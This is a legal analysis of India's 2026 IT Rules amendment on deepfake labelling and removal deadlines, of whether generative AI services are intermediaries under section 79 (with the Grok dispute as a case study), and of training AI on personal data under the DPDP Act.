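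Most of the new duties apply only to "synthetically generated information". This means audio, visual or audiovisual content that someone has used a computer to create or alter so that it appears real, and that depicts a person or event in a way viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The doctor video meets this definition, but a cartoon doctor selling the same powder would not.

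The rules contain three exclusions (SCC Online, 2026). The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning. The second covers the ordinary preparation of documents, presentations and teaching materials, unless the result is a false document. The third covers using a computer solely to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

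The definition of synthetically generated information may not cover some of the content the rules target. For example, the rules require AI tools to block synthetic "false documents", but a forged bank statement depicts neither a person nor an event.

Freshfields points out that the definition also excludes AI-generated text, so a fake news report written by a chatbot needs no label. However, IANS reports that Jitin Prasada spoke of deepfakes in "synthetic audio, video and text" when he described the rules to Parliament in August. Leaving text out is defensible because anyone can copy a paragraph without its label. The removal deadlines still apply to unlawful text.

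### Duties of the AI tool

An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content has extra duties. It is unclear which AI services are intermediaries. The government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 only that this depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The tool in the example is assumed to be an intermediary.

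At least once every three months, the company must warn its users that misusing the tool can lead to punishment, account suspension and removal of the content. It must also use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to stop them from creating or sharing unlawful synthetic content. The rules name four kinds:

- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images made or shared without consent, and obscene, indecent or privacy-invading content;
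- false documents and false electronic records;
- content about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
- false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive.

The doctor video falsely depicts a real person, but the tool would have trouble detecting this because the man's prompt might be identical to one from an advertising agency that the doctor had hired.

Parts of this list go further than the criminal offences. Fake hidden-camera footage of a politician may not be forgery, but the list covers it as a false depiction that is likely to deceive. The list also mentions lack of consent to intimate images, which is not a factor in most of the offences covering sexual images of adults. SCC Online describes the general duty as one to stop content "that breaks the law". That reading might allow a deceptive but lawful video, but a company has little reason to risk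 its legal protection by relying on it.

The tool must put a clear and noticeable label on allowed visual content and a spoken notice at the start of allowed audio. "Where technically feasible", it must also embed permanent metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture and sound) or a similar record of where the content came from. The record should include a unique identifier or details of the tool. The company must not let users remove or hide the label or the metadata.

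### Duties of a large platform before publication

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India are "significant social media intermediaries" and have extra duties. Before publishing a video, such a platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and add a prominent label if the user or the check confirms that it is. The check must take account of the content's nature, format and source, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal.

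The man uploading the doctor video says it is real. The platform can catch the lie quite easily if the file still carries the AI tool's metadata. But if he used a phone to film the video playing on a screen, the metadata is gone, and the platform has to rely on software that looks for signs of AI in the image. The video may then be published without a label.

This video would be unacceptable even with a label. Once a platform learns of a violation involving synthetic content, through a complaint or its own checks, it must act quickly. It may have to remove the video, suspend the account without destroying evidence, and in some cases tell the victim who the user is.

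Nanda (2026) objects in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* that no judge or official supervises this disclosure, so a malicious complainant could use it to unmask and harass someone. Vikaspedia answers that platforms disclose a user's identity only where the law requires it and with due process. The rule does say "in accordance with applicable law", but it does not identify a law that would require a platform to give a complainant a name. A platform could easily refuse the doctor, who may have no other way to find out whom to sue.

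### The removal deadlines

The amendment shortened four deadlines. The table draws on Nanda and on MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions.

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
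| Certain other complaints asking for content to come down | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The newspaper explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) states that these deadlines apply to all content, whether or not AI was involved. The change that may affect the most speech in India is therefore not specific to AI, although it came in an amendment about deepfakes.

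The three-hour period starts when the platform receives the court order or official notice, not when someone uploads a video or an ordinary user complains. Since 15 November 2025, only officials at joint secretary level or above and senior police officers have been able to send such notices (Mondaq). Ministries other than MeitY can also use this route. In May 2026, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued its own notification about sending notices to intermediaries over unlawful information.

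Complaining to the platform about impersonation is faster for the doctor than going to court or the police, because the platform then has two hours to act. If a junior police officer spots the video first, a senior officer has to approve a notice before the platform's three-hour deadline starts. A viewer who complains only that the powder doesn't work would probably have to wait up to seven days.

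### What a platform loses if it fails

A large platform that knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that breaks the rules has failed to exercise due diligence, and it loses safe harbour, its protection from liability for what users post. Losing that protection is not a fine or a conviction, and anyone suing the platform would still have to show that it had itself broken another law, such as defamation law.

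Losing safe harbour is therefore a strong sanction for harmful videos but a weak one for harmless videos. If a platform fails to label a realistic AI video of an imaginary wedding, nobody has a claim against it over that video, so losing protection from such claims has no effect. It is also unsettled whether a platform that fails on one video loses its protection for that video alone or for everything it carries. A cautious company will assume it could lose protection for everything, and that assumption probably does more to secure compliance than the sanction itself.

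### What changed from the October 2025 draft

The draft rules (MeitY, 2025) would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the visual area or the first 10% of an audio clip. The final rules require only that the label be prominent. Nanda welcomed the change, arguing that the 10% figure had no real connection to the aim of the rules. A fixed share is easier to enforce, but a tenth of a phone screen is a lot of space for a label, and the notice on an hour-long recording would have lasted six minutes.

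The draft definition covered any "information" created or altered by computer so that it seemed authentic. Takshashila Institution's *Meity’s yet another definitional stretch* (2025) argued that this was too broad, as the ministry's drafts had often been over several years. The ministry then limited the definition to audio and visual content and added the exclusions for routine work. It changed much of what critics had objected to, though that alone does not prove that the criticism was the reason.

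In other respects the final rules were stricter. The October draft was about labelling and did not propose the three-hour deadline, so commenters had no chance to object to it, and it has since drawn some of the strongest criticism. The ministry also tightened an older duty on large platforms, which previously had to "endeavour" to use technology to screen content and now must use it.

### Labels throughout a video, and other proposals

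MeitY published another set of draft amendments on 30 March 2026. In April it added a proposal to replace "prominent visibility" with a "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label for the whole length of the content, and extended the comment deadline to 7 May, ThePrint reported. A notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. The change would help when someone cuts thirty seconds from the middle of a labelled video, because the clip would still carry the label, but they could still crop it out if it sat near the edge.

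The continuous label seems to have remained a proposal through the summer. On 6 August the government was still describing the duty as "clear labelling". On 22 August an official said the ministry might separately notify a different part of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That part would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action.

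By December the ministry was also working on a rule about takedown notices. Hindustan Times' *MeitY exempts national security-related content blocks from takedown notice rule* (2026) reported that an official said on 8 December the rule would not affect orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which lets the central government block content on grounds such as national security. The official said the government had "no intent or reason to reveal" those orders, which suggests the rule would make other notices more open.

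### Whether the deadlines will remove lawful speech

Nanda argues that platforms will remove too much. With only two or three hours to act, a person has little time to consider context, so platforms will rely on automated tools, which are poor at recognising satire, especially in many Indian languages. Platforms also risk losing their safe harbour if they leave up an unlawful video, but risk very little by removing a lawful one. Smaller companies may struggle to pay for staff who can respond at any hour.

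The government can reply that the three-hour deadline applies only after a court or a senior official has decided that the content is unlawful and given reasons. Digital India, a government website, says the November 2025 changes to the notice procedure make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Requiring a prior decision answers the worry about hasty moderators, but it makes the official's judgment matter much more. A platform that receives a notice at two in the morning has until five to find a lawyer, read the notice and decide whether to resist, so in practice it will comply. In February the ministry took away most of the time platforms had to use the safeguards it had added in November.

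The two-hour deadline is different because the platform itself must judge the complaint. This burden is reasonable for intimate images, since a real or fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon, and wrongly removing a picture for a few days does much less damage than leaving it up. The deadline is harder to justify for impersonation, because a politician can describe almost any parody as impersonation. A user whose post is removed can complain to the platform and then appeal to a government-appointed committee, but that committee aims to decide within 30 days. Separate deadlines for intimate images and impersonation would have been better.

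The IT Rules already require large platforms to publish monthly reports on the complaints they receive and the content they remove. These reports are a poor measure of how the February amendment is working because they do not have to include how often a platform met the two-hour deadline, how many users lied in their declarations, or how many of the removed posts were lawful.

### Whether labels and detection work

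The labelling system depends most on people who do not intend to deceive. An advertising agency will use a tool that adds labels and will truthfully tell the platform that its content is AI-generated. A fraudster can run a freely downloadable model on a home computer, where no intermediary adds a label or metadata. If the fraudster then falsely declares that the content is not AI-generated, the platform's detection software is the only remaining check.

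Mozilla Foundation's *In Transparency We Trust*, a 2024 study, found weaknesses in both visible labels and invisible watermarks. Visible labels left users to deal with the complexities of AI content on their own. Invisible watermarks were harder to remove, but they lost much of their value without reliable and unbiased detection tools, and the study rated their overall fitness only as "fair". Both the technology for marking content and the models that produce fakes have advanced since then.

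Viewers may also start to take a missing label as a sign that a video is real, which would help the fraudster. Labels are still worth having because they deal with the large amount of AI content that people share without bad intent and that later misleads others, and because metadata can help investigators trace a video to the tool that made it. But labels were never likely to do much about the doctor video, for which the impersonation complaint is the better remedy.

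### How far rules under the IT Act can go

Chambers notes that MeitY relied on section 87 of the IT Act for the February amendment. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) cites the same powers for the March draft. It cites two clauses, neither of which mentions labels or AI. One covers the procedure for blocking content under section 69A, and the other lets the government prescribe guidelines that intermediaries must observe to keep safe harbour.

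The second clause is probably wide enough to support a labelling duty, but only as a condition of safe harbour, which explains much of the amendment's design. MeitY could not use the clause to make it a crime to leave a video unlabelled, give the doctor a right to compensation, or impose duties on a developer that is not an intermediary, though Parliament could do all three.

Nanda goes further, arguing that safe harbour under section 79 was designed for passive carriers that do not select or modify what they transmit, and that a platform that screens every upload is no longer passive. Under the amendment, a platform does not lose its protection by removing content under the rules, but a rule cannot override the Act it is made under. The argument is overstated in one respect, because the Act itself calls for platforms to exercise due diligence and to remove unlawful material once they know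 about it. It is stronger on labelling, because a platform that stamps a notice across a user's video has arguably modified it, and the clarification in the rules covers only removing content or disabling access to it.

The February rules may also conflict with the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Shreya Singhal*, which struck down section 66A. The court also held that a platform loses safe harbour for failing to remove content only if it has received a court order or a government notification, because expecting a company to judge millions of complaints would be unreasonable. The February rules require platforms to act on synthetic content when they learn of a violation from an ordinary complaint or from their own checks. A platform could fairly argue that MeitY has used the rules to bring back a requirement that the court had removed from the Act.

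High Court rulings on earlier parts of this system have differed. In September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules in *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India*. The amendment put platforms' safe harbour at risk if they left up content about the government's work that an official fact-checking unit had called fake, false or misleading. The court found that the amendment violated the rights to equality and free speech and went beyond the IT Act. The February rules also require platforms to act against false content, but they are easier to defend because they target realistic fakes that are likely to deceive and do not make the government the judge of claims about itself.

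A year later, in *X Corp v. Union of India*, the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge to Sahyog, the government's portal for sending removal notices to platforms. The judge held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older set of rules and did not control the 2021 ones. X said it would appeal. If that reasoning is upheld on appeal, the three-hour deadline is fairly safe from legal challenge, and the duty to act on ordinary complaints would be safer too.

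The proposed rule on advisories is much harder to justify. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* says that the ministry presented the March package as "clarificatory and procedural" although its changes are substantive and threaten privacy and due process. An amendment to the IT Rules appears in the official gazette and goes before Parliament, which can annul it, but an advisory doesn't have to go through either step. If the proposed rule had been in force in March 2024, MeitY's short-lived demand that platforms get permission for untested AI models might have bound them immediately.

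## AI tools that generate unlawful content themselves

The February 2026 rules bind the company behind an AI tool only if that company is an intermediary. Indian law treats intermediaries as carriers of other people's content, but a chatbot or image generator generates the content itself. It is therefore unclear whether the rules bind the companies behind these tools, and whether section 79 protects them when their tools produce unlawful content.

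### The definition and the conditions for immunity

Under *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a company is an intermediary only if it handles a record, or provides a service with respect to it, "on behalf of another person". The definition applies "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company's status can differ from one record to the next. A company might be an intermediary for a photograph that a user uploads, but not for the image its software makes from that photograph.

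The committee behind the Guidelines criticized the Act for being more than two decades old. This definition is slightly newer, but Parliament still rewrote it 14 years before ChatGPT's release, through *The Information Technology (Amendment) Bill, 2008*.

Section 79, which UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000) reproduces in full, protects an intermediary from liability for "third party information". The intermediary must meet one of two conditions:

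- it only provides access to a communication system that carries or hosts other people's information; or
- it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information.

In either case it must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's guidelines. It loses the protection if it conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove material quickly after gaining "actual knowledge" of the unlawful use or receiving a government notice.

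The section defines third-party information as anything an intermediary deals with "in his capacity as an intermediary". This definition is circular. If an AI company can show that it was acting as an intermediary when its chatbot answered, the answer counts as third-party information even though no third party wrote it.

### One false claim on four services

Suppose a false claim that a schoolteacher has a conviction for theft appears on four different services.

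| Service | Does it initiate the transmission? | Does it select the receiver? | Does it select or modify the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine links to a web page containing the claim | No, the user searches | No | It ranks pages but does not write them |
| A social network carries a user's post | No, the user posts | Arguably, if it recommends the post to strangers | Usually not |
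| A chatbot invents the claim in reply to a question | Probably not, the user asks | No, the user who asks gets the answer | Yes, it writes the answer |
| An agent writes and posts the claim without anyone approving it | Yes | Yes, if it decides where to post | Yes |

Section 79 should still protect search engines. Ranking is a form of selection, but Parliament named search engines in the definition of an intermediary and can hardly have meant to exclude all of them from the section. An AI summary above the links is different because the search company's own system generated it.

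The social network is also fairly safe. In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), the Delhi High Court held that automatically changing the format of users' videos and adding advertisements did not amount to modifying their content. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* cites that case and *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018) for a distinction between passive intermediaries and active ones, which may lose their immunity. That distinction is less settled than the article suggests, because two judges of the same court held in *Amazon v. Amway* (2020) that section 79 does not make it.

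A chatbot company could make the MySpace argument that its process is automatic. This would probably fail, because MySpace's software did not change the substance of each video, while the chatbot supplied the entire accusation against the teacher. The argument is stronger when a user asks a chatbot to repeat or reformat text the user provided.

The agent fails all three tests. Its operator cannot blame the software, because *Section 11 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000) attributes a record to the originator when it comes from a system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically". The originator is most naturally the person who set the agent to work, though a developer that programmed it for that purpose might also qualify. Section 11 settles only whose message it is, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the intent or knowledge that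 the offence requires. The social network that carries the agent's post remains an intermediary for that post.

### The gap the committee conceded

In November 2025, MeitY's committee tentatively concluded that section 79 of the IT Act does not protect many systems that generate content, and it wanted the Act amended to classify them. It also thought the liability of developers and deployers who neglect due diligence needed more discussion.

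Three months later MeitY gave AI tools new duties without settling their classification. As Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* summarises the rules, nobody may use an intermediary's computer resources to generate prohibited synthetic content. This creates a problem for MeitY however a court classifies an image generator:

- If the company is not an intermediary for the images it generates, the rules do not bind it, and it has no legal duty under them to label or block anything.
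- If it is an intermediary but fails the conditions in section 79, the duties apply, but the main penalty for ignoring them is the loss of a protection it never had.
- If it is an intermediary and meets those conditions, the rules work as MeitY intended, but a court would have to accept that generating an image does not involve selecting or modifying information.

MeitY cannot solve this by changing the rules again, because a rule cannot widen the immunity that Parliament wrote into the Act.

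Most large companies will probably comply. Google and Meta run search engines or social networks that need safe harbour, so they have little reason to test whether they must. A company that offers only a chatbot has less to lose, but being an intermediary has consequences even without immunity. For example, an intermediary that disobeys a blocking order under section 69A can face prosecution.

An MP asked the government whether it would issue guidelines separating AI systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. In July 2026, Jitin Prasada told Parliament that an AI service's status depends on what it does and, as *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reported, that the Act is technology-neutral. He did not say which category a chatbot falls into. Technology neutrality is sensible for fraud, where the method makes no difference to the crime. It is much less useful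 here, because the test under section 79 is whether the service composed the content.

### The Grok dispute

The problem became urgent when people used Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Grok's developer, xAI, had bought X in 2025, so the same corporate group generated and hosted the images.

In March 2025, after Grok produced replies full of Hindi profanity, officials were already trying to work out whether the user, the model's creator or the host platform was liable, according to *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses* (Agrawal, 2025). They did not send a formal notice at the time.

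On 2 January 2026 MeitY wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India. It said that users were misusing Grok to create fake accounts and to "host, generate, publish or share" obscene images of women, according to state broadcaster News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). MeitY alleged that X had failed to exercise due diligence under the IT Act and the IT Rules. The February amendment did not yet exist, so MeitY relied on platforms' older duties.

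MeitY directed X to remove unlawful content without delay, act against the users and accounts responsible, and submit a report within 72 hours, according to The Hitavada's *Govt directs X to remove vulgar, unlawful content*. Storyboard18 wrote that the report had to cover Grok's safeguards, the compliance officer's oversight and the mandatory reporting of crimes. X also had to carry out a "technical, procedural and governance-level" review of Grok, as Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026) reported. MeitY warned that X could lose its section 79 exemption and face action under other laws, including the BNS, if it did not comply.

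The removal demand had the firmest legal basis. It required X to act "without vitiating the evidence in any manner", the wording used in section 79 for government notices. The legal basis for the demand to review Grok's design is less clear, because section 79 does not cover how an intermediary should build a product. According to Supreme Court Observer, the Internet Freedom Foundation argued that MeitY has no power under the Act or the rules to issue general compliance directions.

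MeitY extended the deadline to 5 pm on 7 January, Outlook Business reported in *Govt Extends Deadline for X to Submit Report on Grok AI*. X replied that day with a long account of its takedown policies. The government found little in the reply about what X had removed or how it would prevent a repeat, according to Sinha (2026) in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. The government called the reply inadequate and asked for more information, the news agency PTI reported in Telangana Today's *Grok AI row* (2026). Officials particularly wanted to know which technical safeguards would stop the misuse, since X had mostly promised to punish users, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*.

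By 10 January xAI had limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, and the government was considering legal action, according to Storyboard18's *Govt likely to take legal action against Grok over objectionable AI-Generated images* (2026). A day later, Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026) reported that X had assured the authorities it had removed the flagged content and strengthened its controls. Officials said the company had "accepted its mistake".

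Neither MeitY nor X appears to have announced a formal outcome to the dispute, and the government does not appear to have taken X to court over the images. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, blocked Grok. Sinha suggests that MeitY's tone was mild because it was difficult to confront a politically connected American company while the Trump administration was pushing for deregulation. That is plausible, but MeitY also had a legal reason to avoid court, since a judge might have found that the platform rules did not cover Grok's own output.

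MeitY's threat was also weaker than it sounded. Safe harbour is a defence that a company raises when it is sued or prosecuted, so a ministry cannot cancel it like a licence. No court had tested whether X had immunity for Grok's images, although Supreme Court Observer says that X "retains its legal immunity". On the committee's own reasoning, X probably had no immunity for those images. The threat mattered mainly because X needs protection for the millions of posts its users write themselves.

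The episode is still some evidence for the government's approach, since pressure under existing law got content removed in about nine days. But X's visible enforcement was largely against users. Deshpande and Anam (2026) point out in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle* that nobody had independently verified the number of victims or whether X's fixes worked. Limiting the tool to subscribers makes users easier to trace, but a subscriber could still try to digitally undress a colleague in a photograph.

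### Publisher, intermediary or neither

Lawyers disagree about what a company is when its system generates content.

The case for treating an AI tool's company as a publisher is that nobody else composed the words or pictures. The company chose the training data, model and safeguards, and it delivers the result. An article on Mondaq similarly argues that Grok is not purely passive, because its output reflects deliberate design choices. The obscenity offence in section 67 of the IT Act could therefore apply to a company that sends an obscene image to a user.

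It is hard to treat an AI company as a publisher because nobody there reads each answer, whereas a newspaper editor can read a story before printing it. Until the teacher complained, the company would usually lack the state of mind that defamation requires. The label also fits poorly with the IT Rules, which use "publisher" for news outlets and streaming services.

If courts accepted this reading, developers that run their own chatbots would face the greatest risk. A deployer, such as a newspaper that puts a chatbot on its website, could also be liable for presenting the answers as its own. Both would probably block many harmless questions about living people. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be much safer because they never transmit the output. Whoever ran the model would be the publisher, so developers would have a reason to release their models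 and let others host them.

The best argument that a generator is an intermediary is that the definition broadly covers "any service" that a person provides for someone else with respect to a record. The user decides what to make, and the tool carries out the request, much as photo-editing software does. The February rules also implicitly treat at least some AI tools as intermediaries. If this argument succeeds, developers and deployers that run such services could keep safe harbour by exercising due diligence, and victims would have to pursue the user.

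This is reasonable when a user asks for a fake nude, but not in the schoolteacher's case, where the user asked an innocent question and the chatbot made up the conviction. If the company has immunity there, nobody is liable. Removal duties don't help much either. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *Section 79 Safe Harbour and AI Platforms* explains that, under *Shreya Singhal*, an intermediary need not act on a private takedown request. By the time the teacher gets a court order, the user has already read the answer.

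This reading mostly does not cover open-weight models either. When someone generates an image on a home computer, the model's developer provides no service with respect to that image. A website hosting the model is an intermediary for the model file, but that does not make the website responsible for every image people later produce with the model.

The third reading treats a generator as a tool, not as a publisher or an intermediary. Courts judge the company that supplies it under ordinary law, by what the company knew, intended or neglected. This reading fits the text of the Act best, at least for newly generated content, because the Act's definition of an intermediary concerns records that a company handles for someone else, and publication offences often require a state of mind that the company lacks.

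It also leaves the largest gap. Developers and deployers would have no immunity, but no duties under the IT Rules either. Deshpande and Anam warn that stand-alone chatbots could fall into a "regulatory grey zone", with no clear legal requirement for pre-release testing, consent safeguards or independent oversight. Open-weight developers would face even less legal risk, since a prosecutor would usually have to show that they intended to help with a particular crime.

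A company can also have different roles for different content. According to Mondaq's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects*, a platform that merely hosts an unrelated company's chatbot may remain an intermediary, while the AI provider is the originator. This seems right, and it would protect many app stores and messaging services. It helps X less, because X and Grok's developer belong to the same group and X built Grok into its own service.

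### No ruling and no draft amendment

As of early December 2026, no Indian court appears to have decided whether a generative AI service is an intermediary for its own output. The Calcutta High Court came close in *IndiaMART v. OpenAI*, where an online marketplace complained that ChatGPT left out links to its site. Mohapatra uses the case in *Generative AI* to discuss whether such a service is an intermediary or an originator. But the court refused interim relief because the omission was not a trademark injury. A ruling about missing links also could not settle who is liable for a defamatory answer or a fake nude.

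The Bombay High Court's interim order for Asha Bhosle points towards direct liability, since the judge thought that offering a tool to clone her voice violated her rights. That view was also preliminary, and it was more about supplying the tool than about responsibility for each recording.

The government has not published an amendment either. By July 2026 it was looking for gaps in the IT Act and considering whether AI companies should have safe harbour, according to Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour and Why Is India Rethinking It*. Many of these companies probably never had safe harbour, although the article describes the question as whether they should "continue" to receive it. For those companies, a law that granted safe harbour on condition of proper safeguards would provide new protection.

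In November, Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported on possible changes that would make platforms liable for algorithm-driven content. According to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*, the idea was to withdraw safe harbour from social networks that use algorithms to rank, recommend or suppress posts, but it was at an early stage and would need Parliament's approval. This would change the social network's position in the schoolteacher example but leave the chatbot's unsettled.

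Parliament could close most of the gap without a separate AI law. It could define generative services in the IT Act, impose the labelling and blocking duties on them directly, and set a penalty that does not depend on safe harbour. It could also make a company liable for unlawful output only if it had neglected reasonable safeguards or ignored a complaint, an approach close to the committee's idea of graded liability. Open-weight models would need a separate duty that applied at release, because the developer has little control over them afterwards.

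The government may instead deal with classification in its planned AI law. Hindustan Times reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to release the overdue consultation paper within a month.

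## Training AI models on personal data

The Guidelines state that the DPDP Act governs the use of personal data without consent to train AI models, and the Act's text largely supports this. The doubts about who counts as an intermediary don't matter here, because the Act's duties fall on the data fiduciary, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that chooses data for its own model clearly does this. Training also reasonably fits the Act's definition of "processing", which includes collecting, storing, adapting and using data. AK & Partners accept that training and fine-tuning on user data will generally fall within the Act.

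The main duties under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act do not begin until May 2027, and even then the Act will not apply to many of the public posts that AI developers collect.

Suppose an Indian online shop trains a customer-service chatbot on social media posts it scraped (copied automatically from public pages), chats with its own customers, and purchase records it bought from another retailer.

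### Which parts are in force

The government set the Act to take effect in stages through a notification dated 13 November 2025, eight days after it released the Guidelines. A footnote in India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the government's online copy of the statute, lists the dates for each section.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions; the creation of the Data Protection Board; the government's power to make rules; a change to the Right to Information Act |
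| 13 November 2026 | Registration of "consent managers", companies that people can use to give, review and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | The Act's scope; consent, notice and erasure; duties over children's data; extra duties of large companies; exemptions; complaints and penalties; the repeal of section 43A of the IT Act |

The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) follow the same three dates. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025) puts the third stage a day late, on 14 May 2027, because it counts from 14 November, when the notifications appeared in the gazette. MeitY dated the second stage to 13 November 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, so the third stage begins on 13 May 2027.

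The first two stages change almost nothing for AI developers. The early provision that ordinary people are most likely to notice works against them by making it easier for public bodies to refuse information requests involving personal information.

On 22 January 2026, MeitY met Meta, Google, Apple and others and proposed that several provisions take effect immediately, including the exemptions for research and for certain government agencies, according to Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026). Those exemptions would have had little effect, because the duties they covered had not yet begun. IndiaLaw LLP's *Tightening the DPDP Screw* describes a more serious proposal to cut the main compliance period from 18 months to 12, especially for larger companies, which industry groups opposed. The government does not seem to have adopted it, since the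 12 months have passed and in mid-November Rijo still gave May 2027 as the start of the main duties.

In 2026, the government issued a Removal of Difficulties Order that clarified the duty to audit data and the consent requirements for children and people with disabilities (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026).

### What protects people until May 2027

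Until the main duties start, India relies on section 43A of the IT Act and a set of rules from 2011, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn*. Section 43A makes a company pay compensation if its negligent security for sensitive personal data causes someone a wrongful loss or gives someone else a wrongful gain.

The 2011 rules define sensitive data as passwords, financial details such as card numbers, health and medical information, sexual orientation and biometrics. They require a company to get written consent before collecting such data, and they limit its use to the purpose for which it was collected. They exclude anything freely available in the public domain.

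These rules give the people in the shop's training data little protection. The rules do not cover the scraped posts, even those that discuss an illness, because the posts are public. A chat about a late parcel contains nothing sensitive unless the customer types out something like a card number. The purchase records are sensitive only if they include details such as payment data or medicines that reveal a health condition.

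Even a customer whose card number was used to train a model would struggle to win compensation. Section 43A covers poor security, and a company can keep her data secure while training on it without her consent. She would have a much stronger claim if the model later revealed the number to a stranger.

Other parts of the IT Act offer limited help. Section 43 lets the owner or operator of a computer system claim compensation from anyone who copies data from it without permission, so a social network might sue the shop for scraping. AK & Partners similarly apply the section to stolen training data. The section protects the network more than the people who wrote the posts. Section 72A makes it an offence for someone who obtained personal information under a service contract to disclose it without consent or in breach of the contract, intending or expecting to cause wrongful gain or loss. This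 might cover the retailer that sold the records, but a prosecutor would have to prove its state of mind.

The long delay also gives companies a reason to hurry. If the shop collects its data, trains the chatbot and deletes the data before 13 May 2027, it will not have breached any of the Act's main duties. If it keeps the data, it will have to comply from that day, because the Act counts storage as processing.

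### Posts that people have made public

The exclusion for public data is the largest gap in the committee's claim. Section 3 of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2023) exempts personal data from all of the Act's duties if the person concerned has "made or caused to be made publicly available" that data. The section gives the example of a woman who shares her data on social media while blogging her views. The shop could copy her posts, train a model on them and sell it without telling her.

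The exclusion also covers data that someone else had a legal duty to publish, such as the details in a public register of company directors.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* describes the Act as exempting most publicly available personal data. That probably overstates what developers can use, because the exemption depends on who published the data. The Act does not apply to a blogger's own post about her diabetes, but if her cousin writes about it, a developer needs the blogger's consent to use that post. Developers also need consent to use a photograph of someone that a friend posted or a medical file that a hacker leaked.

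A scraper cannot reliably separate data outside the Act from data that needs consent, so almost any large scraped dataset will contain both. A single post can contain facts about its author and about three other people, and copies of it may appear on sites the author has never visited. The Act's wording can also be read either way on whether a post stays outside the Act after its author deletes it or makes her account private, though a company that copied the post while it was public has the better argument.

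The Act applies to processing in India, and to processing abroad if connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A foreign developer whose chatbot is available in India would find it hard to deny that connection. A developer that trains abroad on Indians' data and sells only outside India is not covered.

### Customer chats and the purpose of consent

The customer chats are not public, so the shop needs either consent or one of the Act's "certain legitimate uses".

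Most of those uses concern the state, court orders, emergencies and employment. The only one that might help the shop lets a company use personal data for the stated purpose for which a person volunteered it, unless she indicates that she does not consent. In the Act's example, a pharmacy customer gives her details and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use her details to send it. By the same reasoning, the shop may use a customer's chat to find her parcel, but training a chatbot is a different purpose.

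European companies often justify training on personal data by citing "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the people affected. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has a list of "legitimate uses" but no equivalent ground. The Act is therefore stricter than European law for private data, but much looser for posts that people have published themselves.

The shop therefore needs consent, which must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. It must give a notice before or with its request, describing the data and what it will be used for, and explaining how to withdraw consent and how to complain. In a dispute, the shop must prove that it gave the notice and got consent.

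A line in the terms of service about "improving our services" would probably fail because it is not specific. Making training a condition of customer support would probably fail too, because the shop does not need to train a model on a customer's chat in order to answer it. In another of the Act's illustrations, a user agrees to give a telemedicine app access to her contact list, but her consent does not cover the list because the app doesn't need it to provide telemedicine. A separate box that customers can leave unticked would be much safer.

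The rules are looser for chats from before May 2027. If a customer has already consented, the shop may keep using her chats until she withdraws consent, but it must send her a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable. This allows training only if her earlier consent covered it. A customer also cannot consent for other people, so if she describes her sister's debts in a chat, the shop does not have the sister's consent.

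Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, a shop that wants to train a chatbot on its customers' personal data needs verifiable consent from a parent for any customer under 18. The Act also forbids tracking children or monitoring their behaviour, so training the chatbot to profile them would be risky.

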